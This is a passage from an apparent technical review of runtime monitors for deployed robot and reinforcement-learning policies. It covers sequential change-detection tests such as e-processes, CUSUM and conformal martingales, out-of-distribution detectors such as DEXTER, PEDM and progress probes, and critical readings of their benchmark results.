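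The weighted tests detected every increase in the penalty for using force in all three simulators, usually within a few episodes. The plain mean, CUSUM (a standard test described below) and Hotelling's test, which checks for any change in a set of averages, detected few of these increases. In the pendulum task, the plain mean missed the decline even when the penalty tripled. The variance of the pendulum's rewards differed between steps by up to five orders of magnitude, so a few noisy steps could hide a steady loss in the others.

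These results are impressive, but a higher force cost is close to the ideal case for the method. The higher cost changes only the rewards, so the frozen policy behaves as before and loses some reward at most steps. Changed physics was harder to detect. With a longer pendulum, some rewards fell but the heavily weighted ones rose slightly, and the full weighted test did badly. The partial test handled a similar problem in HalfCheetah but not the pendulum's extreme weights. A combination of the plain mean, Hotelling's test and the partial test was never far behind the best of the three, so it is the safest choice when you don't know what will go wrong.

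With a shorter pendulum, the weighted tests raised alarms even though the average reward had increased. Greenberg and Mannor regard this as an advantage because it reveals a small change before it grows. An owner who only wanted to know whether total reward had fallen would consider these false alarms.

### Evidence as a bet

Another family of tests can limit the probability of a false alarm over a policy's whole lifetime. Suppose a robot should succeed in at least 90% of its episodes. The monitor starts with an evidence score of 1, multiplies it by 0.8 after each success and by 2.8 after each failure, and raises an alarm if the score ever reaches 100.

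At a success rate of exactly 90%, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 2.8 = 1, and at higher rates it is below 1. The evidence against a healthy robot therefore does not grow on average, whatever rule the monitor uses to decide when to stop. A running measure with this property is called an e-process. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses one to check a learned safety certificate rather than a success rate.

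Under Ville's inequality, the probability that a healthy robot's evidence ever reaches c is at most 1/c. Suppose a gambler starts a fair game with 1 and stops on reaching 100. If that happened more than 1% of the time, the gambler would leave with more than 1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. An alarm at 100 therefore caps the lifetime false-alarm probability at 1%, even if the monitor checks after every episode.

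This test assumes less than Greenberg and Mannor's. It needs no reference data beyond a reason for choosing 90%, and the episodes don't have to be independent. It is enough that a healthy robot has at least a 90% chance of success in the next episode *whatever has happened so far*. The outcome can also be any score x between 0 and 1 that should average at least 0.9, because the multiplier

1 + 2(0.9 − x)

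equals 0.8 for a complete success and 2.8 for a complete failure. A robot that sorts 70% of its bricks would multiply the evidence by 1.4.

If the success rate falls to 70%, the logarithm of the evidence grows by an average of

0.7 × ln 0.8 + 0.3 × ln 2.8 = 0.153

per episode. The alarm needs ln 100 = 4.6, so it takes about 30 episodes. For comparison, 21 successes and nine failures give evidence of 98.

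A fall to 85% is much harder to detect. With the same multipliers, the evidence shrinks by an average of 3.5% per episode, and the monitor will probably never raise an alarm. The evidence shrinks on average at any success rate above 82%. The best fixed multipliers for a rate of 85% are 0.94 and 1.5, and even with these, detection takes about 380 episodes.

The monitor can work without a new success rate specified in advance. It can give each of the two bets half of the initial evidence and add up the results. The total is still an e-process, and it takes about 35 episodes to detect a fall to 70% and about 430 to detect a fall to 85%.

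### Why a long healthy record slows the alarm

The evidence falls during normal operation. At a success rate of exactly 90%, the first pair of multipliers reduces it by about 9% per episode in the long run, although its average across many robots stays at 1 because a few sequences reach high values by chance. After 100 healthy episodes, it is typically around 0.00006. If the robot then breaks, the evidence first has to climb back to 1.

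Restarting the test avoids the problem. CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", never lets a new episode start from evidence below 1:

new evidence = multiplier × max(old evidence, 1)

The Shiryaev–Roberts method uses (old evidence + 1) instead, which is equivalent to starting a new test at every episode and adding all the tests together. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) generalizes both methods to any suitable sequence of e-processes. It defines an e-detector as a running measure whose expected value, when monitoring of a healthy system stops, is at most the expected number of observations made by then. With an alarm threshold of c, the average time until a false alarm is therefore at least c observations.

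This is a much weaker guarantee. Raising an alarm at 100 now ensures an average of at least 100 episodes before a false alarm, but no longer limits the chance of *ever* raising one to 1%. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) point out in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* that the two guarantees are incompatible. A monitor with a finite average time to a false alarm will eventually raise one, while a monitor whose lifetime chance of a false alarm is limited to less than 100% has some chance of never raising one, which makes its average time infinite.

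As a compromise, the monitor can start a new test at every episode but give each a smaller share of the initial evidence than the last, with the shares adding up to at most 1. This keeps the lifetime limit, and the delay grows only with the logarithm of the healthy period. In the table, the test that starts at episode k receives a share of 1/(k(k + 1)). The figures show roughly how many episodes are needed to detect a fall from 90% to 70%.

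| Healthy episodes before the fall | One test, alarm at 100 | Shared restarts, alarm at 100 | CUSUM, alarm at 100 | CUSUM, alarm at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 35 | 30 | 60 |
| 100 | 94 | 91 | 30 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 671 | 121 | 30 | 60 |
| 10,000 | 6,440 | 151 | 30 | 60 |
| **False-alarm guarantee** | 1% ever | 1% ever | Every 100 episodes or more, on average | Every 10,000 episodes or more, on average |

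The single test is the worst choice for a robot that will run for years. CUSUM with an alarm at 10,000 suits an owner who can tolerate an occasional unnecessary inspection. If a false alarm would shut down a plant, shared restarts may be worth the extra delay.

A monitor can have a long average time to a false alarm even if it often raises one on the first day, provided it otherwise runs for decades without one. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas's restarted tests rule this out. With a threshold of c, the chance of a false alarm within the first m observations is at most m/c. At a threshold of 10,000, that is at most 1% for the first 100 episodes.

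### How fast any monitor can be

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how quickly data can reveal a change. If healthy outcomes have probabilities p(x) and outcomes after the change have probabilities q(x), it is

D = Σ q(x) ln[q(x)/p(x)]

This is also the average growth per episode in the logarithm of the evidence under the best fixed bet. With an alarm threshold of c, the delay is therefore about ln(c)/D. For a healthy rate of 90% and an alarm at 100:

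| Success rate after the change | D per episode | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.154 | 30 episodes |
| 80% | 0.044 | 100 episodes |
| 85% | 0.012 | 380 episodes |
| 88% | 0.002 | 2,200 episodes |

Halving the decline makes the delay roughly three to four times as long. Raising the threshold from 100 to 1,000 makes the guarantee against false alarms ten times as strict but lengthens each delay by only half.

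The divergence also shows why weighting rewards helps. In the example with variances of 1 and 9, a drop of 1 point in both rewards gives a divergence of 0.56 per episode. The plain total gives 0.20, which is again smaller by a factor of 2.8. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas proved that reducing an observation to a single score never increases the divergence and usually lowers it. Recording only whether each episode succeeded can lose information in the same way, so detailed rewards are normally the better choice for an owner who has them.

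### Comparing new results with old ones

When the expected success rate or return is unknown, a monitor can rank each new episode's return among all the returns so far. If nothing has changed, the new return is equally likely to have any rank, whatever the distribution of returns. A run of low ranks is evidence of a decline. The monitor can track this evidence with a running score, for instance by multiplying the score by 1.5 for the lowest rank, by 0.5 for the highest, and by values in between for the rest. Tests of this kind are called conformal test martingales.

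They also lose evidence during long healthy periods, and Bhattacharyya and Ramdas showed that the delay of the existing versions can grow in proportion to the period's length. In one of their simulations, restarts with shared initial evidence cut the typical delay by a factor of about 350 for the changes that came latest. With suitable bets, the delay after a long healthy period of T observations comes close to ln(T)/D, and no method with the same kind of guarantee can do much better.

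A change soon after launch can be hard to detect. If a robot has 10 healthy episodes and then 90 bad ones, most of the returns in the ranking are bad, so the latest bad one no longer stands out. Ranking each new return against a fixed set of reference data avoids this.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) extends conformal tests to distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones. The method monitors a predictor, such as a program that estimates a patient's risk of infection. The main test ranks the size of each prediction error, and a second test uses only the inputs. If the inputs change, the method gives more weight to earlier cases that resemble the new ones. An alarm from the main test means either that the inputs have changed too much for this weighting to correct or, if the second test has found no change, that the same inputs now lead to different outcomes.

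In medical-expenditure data, the mix of patients changed without making the predictions less reliable. An ordinary conformal test raised an alarm, but WATCH adapted and did not. WATCH's main test detected harmful changes about as fast as the ordinary conformal test, and both were much faster than an earlier method that tracks the predictor's error rate. The table gives the average detection delay, measured in observations, with a lifetime false-alarm limit of 1%.

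| Dataset | WATCH | Tracking the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medical expenditure | 116 | 537 |
| Bike sharing | 190 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 |

When the methods had to guarantee only an average of 20,000 observations between false alarms, the gap was much smaller, and it disappeared on the bike-sharing data.

The experiments all used supervised prediction, so they give little evidence of how quickly WATCH would detect a failing policy. WATCH also requires the correct answer for every case, much as a reward monitor requires the reward. But its distinction between harmless and harmful change would be useful for robots. For example, new carpet changes what a cleaning robot sees, but the owner needs an alarm only if the robot cleans worse.

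The main theorem in *WATCH* needs a condition that earlier versions of the paper left out. The next observation can depend on which observations came before, but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues found the gap while reviewing the theory with an AI model, Claude Opus 5, and they now give a counterexample with three observations. The practical test meets the condition, so their experimental results stand. The individual steps of a policy usually don't meet it, because the next state depends on the latest one, but whole episodes are more likely to.

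### The assumptions that remain

Greenberg and Mannor's method and the ranking tests assume that episodes do not influence one another. On a real robot they often do, because motors stay warm from one attempt to the next and an object starts wherever the last attempt left it. Suppose a monitor averages the returns of 20 episodes, and any two returns have a correlation of 0.2 because the episodes share the same weather. The variance of that average is then almost five times what it would be for independent episodes, and a single check designed for a 5% false-alarm rate has an actual rate of about 23%. Treating each day as one long episode would help, but would leave far fewer episodes to learn from.

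The success-rate test allows some dependence, but it requires the chance of success to stay at or above 90% in all conditions. A robot that succeeds 95% of the time in dry weather and 80% in rain may average above 90% over a year, but the 1% limit no longer holds because the robot falls below 90% whenever it rains.

Reference data must also cover the full normal range of healthy operation. A monitor trained only on data from July may flag every winter as a fault. In HalfCheetah, Greenberg and Mannor needed about 300 reference episodes to set the false-alarm rate reliably, and 3,000 gave nearly the same results as 10,000. The drawer-opening station described earlier could collect 300 attempts in a little over seven hours, but that would end shortly before its motors began to overheat. A monitor trained on those attempts might therefore flag an ordinary hot motor as a new fault.

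Choosing a target success rate still requires data. If a new robot succeeds in 45 of 50 trials, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 97%. A 90% target might then trigger an alarm for a robot that has not changed, or miss a large decline in one that started at 97%.

The owner must also decide how much decline matters. Greenberg and Mannor test for any decline from the reference data, so with enough episodes even a trivial decline can raise an alarm. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) recommends setting an acceptable decline in advance and testing whether performance has fallen by more than that.

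Finally, the monitor must observe the reward. Simulators provide it at every step, but after deployment it may be hard to measure, late or missing. Dolin and colleagues describe the same problem in medicine, where the correct diagnosis may arrive long after the prediction or never. Any wait for the outcome adds to the detection delay.

An automatic judge can supply the missing outcomes, but its mistakes also slow the monitor down. If the robot's success rate falls to 70% and the judge accepts 30% of failures as successes, the measured rate is 79%. The success-rate test then needs about 115 episodes to detect the drop instead of 30. If the judge accepts every failure, the monitor will almost certainly never raise an alarm. This is one reason to use monitors that don't need rewards.

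## Monitoring observations, transitions and the policy's own outputs

When the reward is late or missing, a robot still produces other data at every step. Its software can record each observation, the command that followed and the next observation. Engineers with access to the policy can also record its planned actions and its activations, the intermediate numbers its network computes between observation and action. A monitor can learn what this data looks like during normal operation and raise an alarm when the data changes.

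A change in the observations, transitions or policy outputs is only indirect evidence of a problem, since some changes are harmless. Monitoring can also miss a problem, as when a robot with a slightly worn gripper drops objects while all its readings look ordinary.

### Unusual observations

The simplest out-of-distribution detectors look at one observation at a time. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an observation x lies from the average μ of the reference data:

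z = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the readings. Suppose the cleaning robot's two wheel speeds each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, because the robot mostly drives straight. If both wheels run 2 above average, z is 4.2. If one runs 1 above average and the other 1 below, z is 20, because their speeds rarely differ that much.

The distance can mislead when healthy data forms separate clusters. If the robot works in two rooms, its average position may be inside the wall between them, and a reading from inside that wall would get a perfect score of 0. A kernel density estimate avoids this by measuring how many reference observations xᵢ lie close to the new one:

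z = −log [ (1/n) Σ K(x − xᵢ) ]

K is a function that is large near zero and small elsewhere. The method works less well when an observation contains many numbers, as an image does, because even healthy observations are far from one another.

Neither score uses the order of events. If readings start to arrive ten steps late, each is still normal, so the delay should not trigger either detector.

### Patterns over a few steps

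*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) introduces DEXTER, a method for finding faults that persist over time, such as a smudge on a lens. DEXTER takes the last ten values of each sensor reading and computes hundreds of statistics, such as the number of peaks and how closely each value resembles the one before.

An isolation forest then scores these statistics. It splits the reference data repeatedly at random values, and an unusual window tends to end up alone after only a few splits. DEXTER has one forest, F, for each of the m readings and averages their scores:

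score = (1/m) Σ F_d(statistics of the last ten values of reading d)

Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, replaced DEXTER's 794 statistics with two. One is the average of the window, and the other measures how similar the last value is to the earlier ones:

k = c · exp[ −Σ (x_last − xᵢ)² / σ² ]

The constants c and σ set the scale and sensitivity. DEEDEE trained in about 2 seconds, compared with 20 minutes for DEXTER. DEEDEE scored higher in 16 of 24 tests with time-correlated noise, but DEXTER did at least as well in 17 of 20 tests with other faults.

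DEEDEE can miss a change in the order of the nine earlier values, because rearranging them changes neither of its statistics. Both methods also score each reading separately, so if one wheel runs slightly fast and the other slightly slow, each speed can look normal. The Mahalanobis distance would reveal the disagreement.

### Errors in predicting the next state

PEDM, short for "probabilistic ensemble dynamics model", checks whether actions still have their usual effects. Several networks learn from healthy data to predict the next state from the current state and action. Each outputs a range of possible next states, from which the detector draws samples. In the version that *OOD-RL-Bench* tests, the score is the squared distance from the actual next state s′ to the closest sample:

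z = min ‖s′ − sampled prediction‖²

This test can miss a constant sensor error, as the robot arm's adapter did, because the error shifts the current reading and the next one by the same amount.

Slow wear is also hard to detect by checking one step at a time. Suppose errors in predicting a robot's position have a standard deviation of 2 mm, and a worn wheel shifts them all by 0.5 mm in the same direction. If the errors are independent, a monitor that averages them would need about 144 steps for the shift to reach three standard errors. A monitor that averages squared errors would need about 4,600 steps, because squaring discards the direction of the errors.

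Nasvytis and colleagues compared PEDM with DEXTER using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen faulty step scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. They also measured the time to an alarm, using a cumulative test like the CUSUM method described earlier and a target of false alarms in 1% of healthy episodes. These results come from Cartpole, in which a simulated cart balances a pole:

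| Change | PEDM, AUROC | DEXTER, AUROC | PEDM, steps to alarm | DEXTER, steps to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong sensor noise becomes correlated over time | 0.60 | 0.93 | 199 | 15 |
| Actions slightly too strong or weak | 0.59 | 0.76 | 153 | 45 |
| Actions much too strong or weak | 0.94 | 0.64 | 2 | 50 |

PEDM detects severe changes in dynamics almost immediately, while DEXTER is better at detecting small or persistent ones. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

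### A detection guarantee and its price

Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, also test transitions, but they aim to guarantee a minimum detection rate. Five networks learn to compress each next state into a few numbers and reconstruct it, given the state before. The score of network i is its reconstruction error:

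rᵢ = ‖s′ − reconstruction by network i‖²

The detector flags a transition if all five errors reach a threshold. Prashant and colleagues choose a tolerance δ and set the threshold so that a fraction δ of the errors on healthy transitions fall below it. They state that this guarantees a detection rate of 1 − δ.

Healthy data alone cannot support that guarantee, because it contains no information about errors after a change. We must also assume that errors on changed transitions are at least as large as errors on healthy ones. This assumption can fail when an autoencoder reconstructs an unfamiliar state too well.

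The detection guarantee brings a very high false-alarm rate, because 95% of healthy errors lie above the threshold when δ is 0.05. If all five networks must agree, the detector still flags between 75% and 95% of healthy transitions, and the guaranteed detection rate falls to 75%, even under the extra assumption. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge the high false-alarm rate and use several networks to reduce it. A threshold above 95% of healthy errors would limit false alarms to about 5% of healthy transitions, but it would not guarantee detection.

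On altered environments in four simulators, the method's scores had an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.81, higher than PEDM's and DEXTER's in each. But DEXTER did better in three of the four when the change was a random disturbance of the actions. AUROC covers every possible threshold, so these results don't test the guarantee.

### One lander, eight detectors and nine faults

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, one frozen DQN policy lands a simulated spacecraft. Each observation contains the lander's position, velocity, tilt and rotation, and whether each leg touches the ground. The experimenters trained the eight detectors on 30 flights without faults. They then collected 20 flights of up to 500 steps for each of nine faults, with the fault starting at step 166.

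Four of the nine faults occurred during flight, so the policy reacted to them and changed the lander's course. The experimenters added the other five to recordings of fault-free flights afterwards. Those five tests show whether a detector can recognize corrupted data, but not how a lander relying on that data would have flown.

PEDM had the highest average AUROC, 0.874. A detector based on statistics of short windows came second with 0.839, and the kernel density estimate was third with 0.730. The table shows the best detector for each fault. Delays are in steps, and a flight without an alarm counts as a delay of 334, the number of steps left after the fault begins.

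| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | Its average delay | Shortest average delay of any detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Readings drop to zero | Window statistics | 0.998 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled in time | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0 | 0 |
| Readings shifted and more variable | Density | 0.997 | 0 | 0 |
| Readings arrive late | PEDM | 0.697 | 323 | 73 |
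| Engine command sticks | Density | 0.919 | 45 | 32 |
| Every movement too large | PEDM | 0.927 | 297 | 27 |
| Movements too large only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 334 | 146 |
| Movements gradually become too large | PEDM | 0.869 | 326 | 81 |

Across all nine faults, PEDM took an average of 272 steps to raise an alarm, the longest of the eight detectors, while the window-statistics detector took 49.

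A detector can rank steps well and still fail to raise an alarm. Suppose 99 of 100 healthy steps score 1, one rough landing scores 10, and every faulty step scores 5. A faulty step scores higher than a healthy one 99% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.99. But if the alarm threshold is the highest healthy score, 10, the fault never triggers an alarm. PEDM's threshold in the benchmark was likewise the highest score on healthy flights held back from training.

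A lower threshold would have given earlier alarms but more false ones. PEDM would have had to flag 38% of healthy steps, averaged over the nine faults, to detect 95% of faulty steps. That is far too many for a monitor that acts on single steps, though a cumulative test could still use the scores.

Some of the short delays may also be false alarms that happened to come soon after the fault. Most of the other detectors used a high percentile of healthy scores as their threshold. If the threshold were the 99th percentile and steps were independent, a healthy flight would have a 97% chance of a false alarm within 334 steps. When readings arrived late, the window-statistics detector raised an alarm after 73 steps on average, but its AUROC of 0.533 was close to guessing, so it may not have been responding to the fault.

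The size of the fault matters too. In the test with uniformly larger movements, PEDM's AUROC of 0.927 came from multiplying every movement by 2.2. Smaller changes were much harder to separate:

| Movements multiplied by | PEDM, AUROC | Healthy steps flagged in order to detect 95% of faulty steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 0.61 | 70% |
| 1.3 | 0.71 | 56% |
| 1.6 | 0.83 | 40% |
| 1.9 | 0.88 | 29% |
| 2.2 | 0.93 | 17% |

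Gradual wear would begin at the top of this table, where PEDM does little better than guessing on any single step.

The AUROC for the main-engine fault is low partly because the benchmark counts every step after step 166 as faulty, even though the dynamics are normal when the main engine is off. If the engine fired on 27% of those steps, a detector that recognized all of them and scored the rest at random would have an AUROC of 0.27 + 0.73/2 = 0.635, almost exactly PEDM's result. The fault may therefore affect few steps rather than be hard to recognize. But PEDM never raised an alarm for it in 20 flights.

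The benchmark also corrects for a bias that could affect other tests. The end of a healthy flight differs from the beginning, so some detectors' scores rise with time even without a fault. One detector, which measures how quickly similar trajectories diverge, separated early from late steps of healthy flights with an AUROC of 0.81. Comparing each faulty step with the same step of a healthy flight lowered this detector's average AUROC on the nine faults from 0.90 to 0.54.

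All these results come from one policy and one simulator with only eight numbers per observation. They are good evidence that different faults need different detectors, but the detectors could easily rank differently on a robot with cameras.

### How predictable the loop is

Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026), in *The Informational Cost of Agency*, monitor how well observations, actions and outcomes predict one another. They call their measure bipredictability:

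P = I(S, A; S′) / [H(S) + H(A) + H(S′)]

S is the observation, A is the action and S′ is the next observation. H is entropy, a variable's uncertainty in bits. I is mutual information, which is how much knowing S and A reduces uncertainty about S′.

Suppose the cleaning robot is in one of two rooms and either stays or switches rooms, with every combination equally likely. Each variable then has an entropy of 1 bit. If the robot always ends up where it should, the mutual information is also 1 bit, and P is 1/3. If it ends up in the wrong room 10% of the time, the mutual information falls to 0.53 bits and P to 0.18.

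P cannot detect a change that leaves outcomes equally predictable. If a software error swapped the two commands, the robot would switch rooms whenever it should stay, but P would still be 1/3.

The monitor tracks three more quantities: the uncertainty about the outcome given the observation and action, the uncertainty about the observation and action given the outcome, and the difference between the two. It raises an alarm if any of the four signals moves more than three standard deviations from its average in healthy operation.

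Hafez and colleagues tested it on 21 frozen policies in the HalfCheetah simulator. Each policy ran for 50 episodes under each of eight disturbances, such as 1% sensor noise or 10% stronger gravity, which began in episode 15. The monitor detected 89.3% of the disturbances, while the same three-standard-deviation rule applied to average reward detected 44.0%. A new measurement window started every 50 steps, and the typical delay was 42 windows for the monitor and 184 for the reward rule.

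The comparison gives bipredictability an advantage, because any of its four signals can raise an alarm in each window, while reward is only one signal. Each of the four detected between 69% and 73% of disturbances by itself, so the extra signals explain only part of the gap.

A more serious problem is that Hafez and colleagues did not measure false alarms on separate undisturbed runs. They used the healthy episodes before each disturbance to set the limits, so those episodes cannot provide an independent test. The 36 disturbed episodes contain about 120 non-overlapping windows. If the signals were independent and normally distributed, any given signal would cross its limit by chance in about 28% of undisturbed runs, and at least one of the four would do so in about 73%. The real signals are related, which lowers the second figure, but the windows overlap, which gives each signal more chances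 to cross.

Both detection rates could therefore include many false alarms. A fair comparison would adjust the limits so that both monitors raised false alarms equally often on undisturbed runs. It would also use a stronger reward test, since Greenberg and Mannor found that the plain average misses many declines in this simulator.

Hafez and colleagues also found that P averaged 0.33 in healthy operation, and they interpret this as a general drawback of responding to observations. But the calculation gives exactly 1/3 even for random data if no observation, action or outcome repeats within a window. Their windows contain only 300 steps, so this average is weak evidence for a general law.

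### Changing plans and stalled progress

The next monitors are for robot policies that learned by imitation. The same ideas can apply to a policy trained by reward if it produces the same kind of output. A monitor based on activations requires only access to the policy's network.

Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, describes Sentinel, a monitor for policies that plan several actions ahead. Such a policy plans h actions, carries out the first k and then plans again, so two successive plans overlap by h − k actions. Sentinel's first part, called STAC, compares them:

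score = D(old plan for the shared steps, new plan for the shared steps)

D is a statistical distance between two probability distributions. It compares distributions instead of individual sampled plans because a policy may give equal probability to two routes round an obstacle. Two sampled plans could then go opposite ways even if the policy's distribution had not changed.

A robot's plans can be consistent even when it is standing still, so Sentinel's second part uses a vision-language model to assess from video whether the task is progressing. Together, the two parts detected over 97% of failures in tests with simulated and real robots. Sentinel requires successful attempts and a description of the task, but no examples of failure. It also requires a policy that can produce many alternative plans, which rules out many reinforcement-learning policies that output one action at a time.

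Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, estimate progress from the policy's activations instead. They worked with π₀.₅, a vision-language-action model. Their probe multiplies the activations by learned weights and adds them up to predict the share of the task that remains. The score compares this prediction with what a typical successful attempt would have left at time t:

score = predicted share remaining − (1 − t/μ)

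where μ is the average length of a successful attempt. If μ is 200 steps and the probe predicts at step 150 that 60% of the task remains, the score is 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35. The probe needs access to the model's activations but no examples of failure, and it runs in 0.026 milliseconds.

In simulation, the probe separated failed from successful attempts with an AUROC of 0.909, and 0.900 on tasks left out of its training. The AUROC of two detectors of unusual images fell from about 0.88 to 0.66 on those tasks, probably because a new task looks unusual even when the robot performs it well.

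Part of the probe's success may come from elapsed time, because the score rises with time even if the prediction never changes, and failed attempts often last until the time limit. Comparing the probe with an alarm based only on elapsed time would show how much the activations add. The alarms also came late. With false alarms in 5% of successful attempts, the probe had detected none of the failures a quarter of the way through an attempt, 19% halfway through and 64% by the end.

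On a real arm, the AUROC for separating failed from normal moments ranged from 0.92 for moving an open bag of candy to 0.26 for pouring coffee beans, which is worse than guessing. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that spilled beans may barely change the activations. But the AUROC for pouring was 0.84 when they left that task out of training. With only 20 attempts per task, neither figure for pouring is reliable.

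STAC did no better than guessing in these tests, with an AUROC of 0.48 in simulation. The tests left out Sentinel's video check and used a different kind of policy, so the result doesn't contradict the 97%, but it suggests that consistent plans don't reliably indicate success for every model.

### Predicting failure before acting

*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) combines two estimates of risk. A detector estimates the current risk from camera images. A second network predicts how the detector's internal representation of the scene will change if the robot carries out its planned actions, and the detector then estimates the risk of the predicted scene. ReAP raises an alarm if either risk crosses its threshold.

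Both parts learn from successful and failed attempts. The target risk is 0 throughout a successful attempt and rises steadily from 0 to 1 during a failed one. Nobody has to mark when the failure began, but this labelling can teach the detector to treat a scene as risky before anything has gone wrong.

The monitors differ in what they need:

| Monitor | Access to the policy | Examples of failure |
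|---|---|---|
| Distance, density, DEXTER, DEEDEE | None | No |
| PEDM, bipredictability | Its commands | No |
| STAC | Many sampled plans | No |
| Progress probes | Internal activations | No |
| ReAP | Planned actions, for the second estimate | Yes |

Liu and colleagues compared ReAP with other monitors in four combinations of policy and simulator. Their main measure averages two numbers. One is the share of successful attempts without a false alarm. The other is the average share of a failed attempt that remains when the alarm comes, counting missed failures as zero. ReAP had the highest score in all four combinations, but in three of them another monitor had higher balanced accuracy, which ignores when the alarm comes.

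Their published measures are enough to calculate each monitor's detection and false-alarm rates. The table compares ReAP with the most accurate rival in those three combinations. RND detects unusual images, and FIPER combines such detection with a measure of uncertainty about actions. The last column counts a missed failure as 100%.

| Policy | Monitor | Failures detected | False alarms in successful attempts | Average time of alarm, as a share of the failed attempt |
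|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | ReAP | 81% | 27% | 33% |
| | FIPER | 69% | 7% | 81% |
| π₀ | ReAP | 78% | 5% | 40% |
| | RND | 84% | 9% | 41% |
| π₀.₅ | ReAP | 86% | 29% | 31% |
| | FIPER | 85% | 22% | 49% |

With OpenVLA, ReAP's alarms came much earlier, but it also interrupted about four times as many successful attempts. That trade-off could be worthwhile for a robot carrying hot liquid but a nuisance for one sorting laundry. ReAP scored 0.70 on the main measure with OpenVLA, a moderate improvement on the 0.5 that a useless monitor would score by raising an alarm at the start of every attempt.

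In tests on a real robot, ReAP had the best main score on stacking plates and picking up cubes, but a monitor trained on activations and examples of failure scored higher on folding cloth. ReAP's image detector took about 10 milliseconds per check, and predicting the consequences of planned actions added about 14 milliseconds to each policy decision. STAC took 224 milliseconds, including the time to sample many plans.

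The failed attempts used to train and test ReAP came from the same policies and tasks. The results therefore show how well it recognizes familiar kinds of failure, but they are much weaker evidence of how well it would detect a fault that first appears after months of wear.

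## From alarm to response, and how adaptation and monitoring interact

An alarm shows only that some measurement no longer matches the reference data. The right response depends on what changed and whether the change does any harm.

### Two changes that look like none

In the mirrored-camera example from Wibowo and colleagues, described earlier, an agent's usual starting side and its camera change together, so the agent still sees "left" on 70% of starts. A complete record of states and observations would reveal the shift at once, because the agent was on the left whenever it saw "left" before the shift and is on the right whenever it sees "left" afterwards. Separate changes can never cancel out in such a record, but a monitor with only the observations cannot detect the shift until the agent moves.

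An agent can detect a fault by moving, but this doesn't identify the cause. Suppose the agent commands a move to the left and the image shows a move to the right. Either a mirrored camera or a motor with reversed wires would cause this, and in both cases reversing every command makes the image respond as expected. That fixes the problem if the wires were reversed. But if the camera is mirrored, the agent now drives right when it means to go left, and it ends up on the wrong side of the room while every observation looks normal. Only a measurement that doesn't come from the camera, such as a bump sensor on one wall, can separate the two causes.

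### Harmful and harmless shifts

Many changes need no response. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, proposed testing for harmful changes instead of for any difference. A change is harmful if it raises the model's expected loss above its level under the original conditions by enough to matter. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies this definition. As with the success-rate test, larger declines in performance are quicker to detect.

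Prinster and colleagues illustrate the difference with a program that predicts the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. If the patients become younger, the inputs shift, but the predictions remain good because the training data included many young adults, whose risk is also easier to predict. If a new microbe makes children severely ill, the patients' ages may stay the same while the predictions become dangerously wrong. A monitor that tracks only age would raise a needless alarm in the first case and miss the problem in the second.

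For a policy, the loss could be the share of failed episodes, but an average can hide a serious problem. If a cleaning robot does slightly better in nine rooms but starts falling down the stairs in the tenth, its average loss might still fall, unless the loss counts a tumble down the stairs as much worse than missed dirt. Where outcomes are difficult to collect, one practical compromise is to monitor observations continuously and have a person score a sample of episodes after an alarm.

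### Finding the cause

In *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024) ran two monitors at once to distinguish a failing sensor from a new environment. In their main test, a simulated aircraft taxis along a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error from camera images, and a conventional controller steers. The system was not trained with reinforcement learning, but a frozen policy that acts on images has the same problem.

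One monitor examines the images and the other examines the distance and heading errors. A noisy camera should mainly change the images, whereas a new airport should change both. Each monitor uses a small network to guess which of two samples is more recent. If nothing has changed, the network can only guess at random. A right guess multiplies the evidence by 1.46 and a wrong guess by 0.54. As with the earlier betting test, raising an alarm when the evidence reaches 100 limits each monitor's chance of a false alarm to 1%.

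Reaching 100 takes at least 13 right guesses. With a noisy camera, the alarm came after an average of 15 samples, compared with 38 for a conformal test. In a later experiment, Hindy and colleagues recorded when each monitor raised its alarm:

| What changed | Image monitor | Distance and heading monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy camera | 15.5 samples | 26.2 samples |
| New airport | 22.7 samples | 16.4 samples |

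Both monitors eventually raise an alarm in either case, so the diagnosis depends on which alarm comes first. This rule gave the correct diagnosis every time for these two changes. For a change in brightness, a third monitor, designed to detect it, raised the first alarm in 89% of trials. The 1% limit applies only to the chance of an alarm when nothing has changed, not to the chance of a wrong diagnosis. A cause that nobody designed a monitor for could also trigger one of the existing monitors first.

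A wrong diagnosis can be harmful. The table shows the mean squared error of the network's estimates after each response. Before the changes, the error was 0.17.

| Response | Noisy camera | New airport |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.885 | 0.771 |
| Retrain, all data weighted equally | 0.549 | 0.430 |
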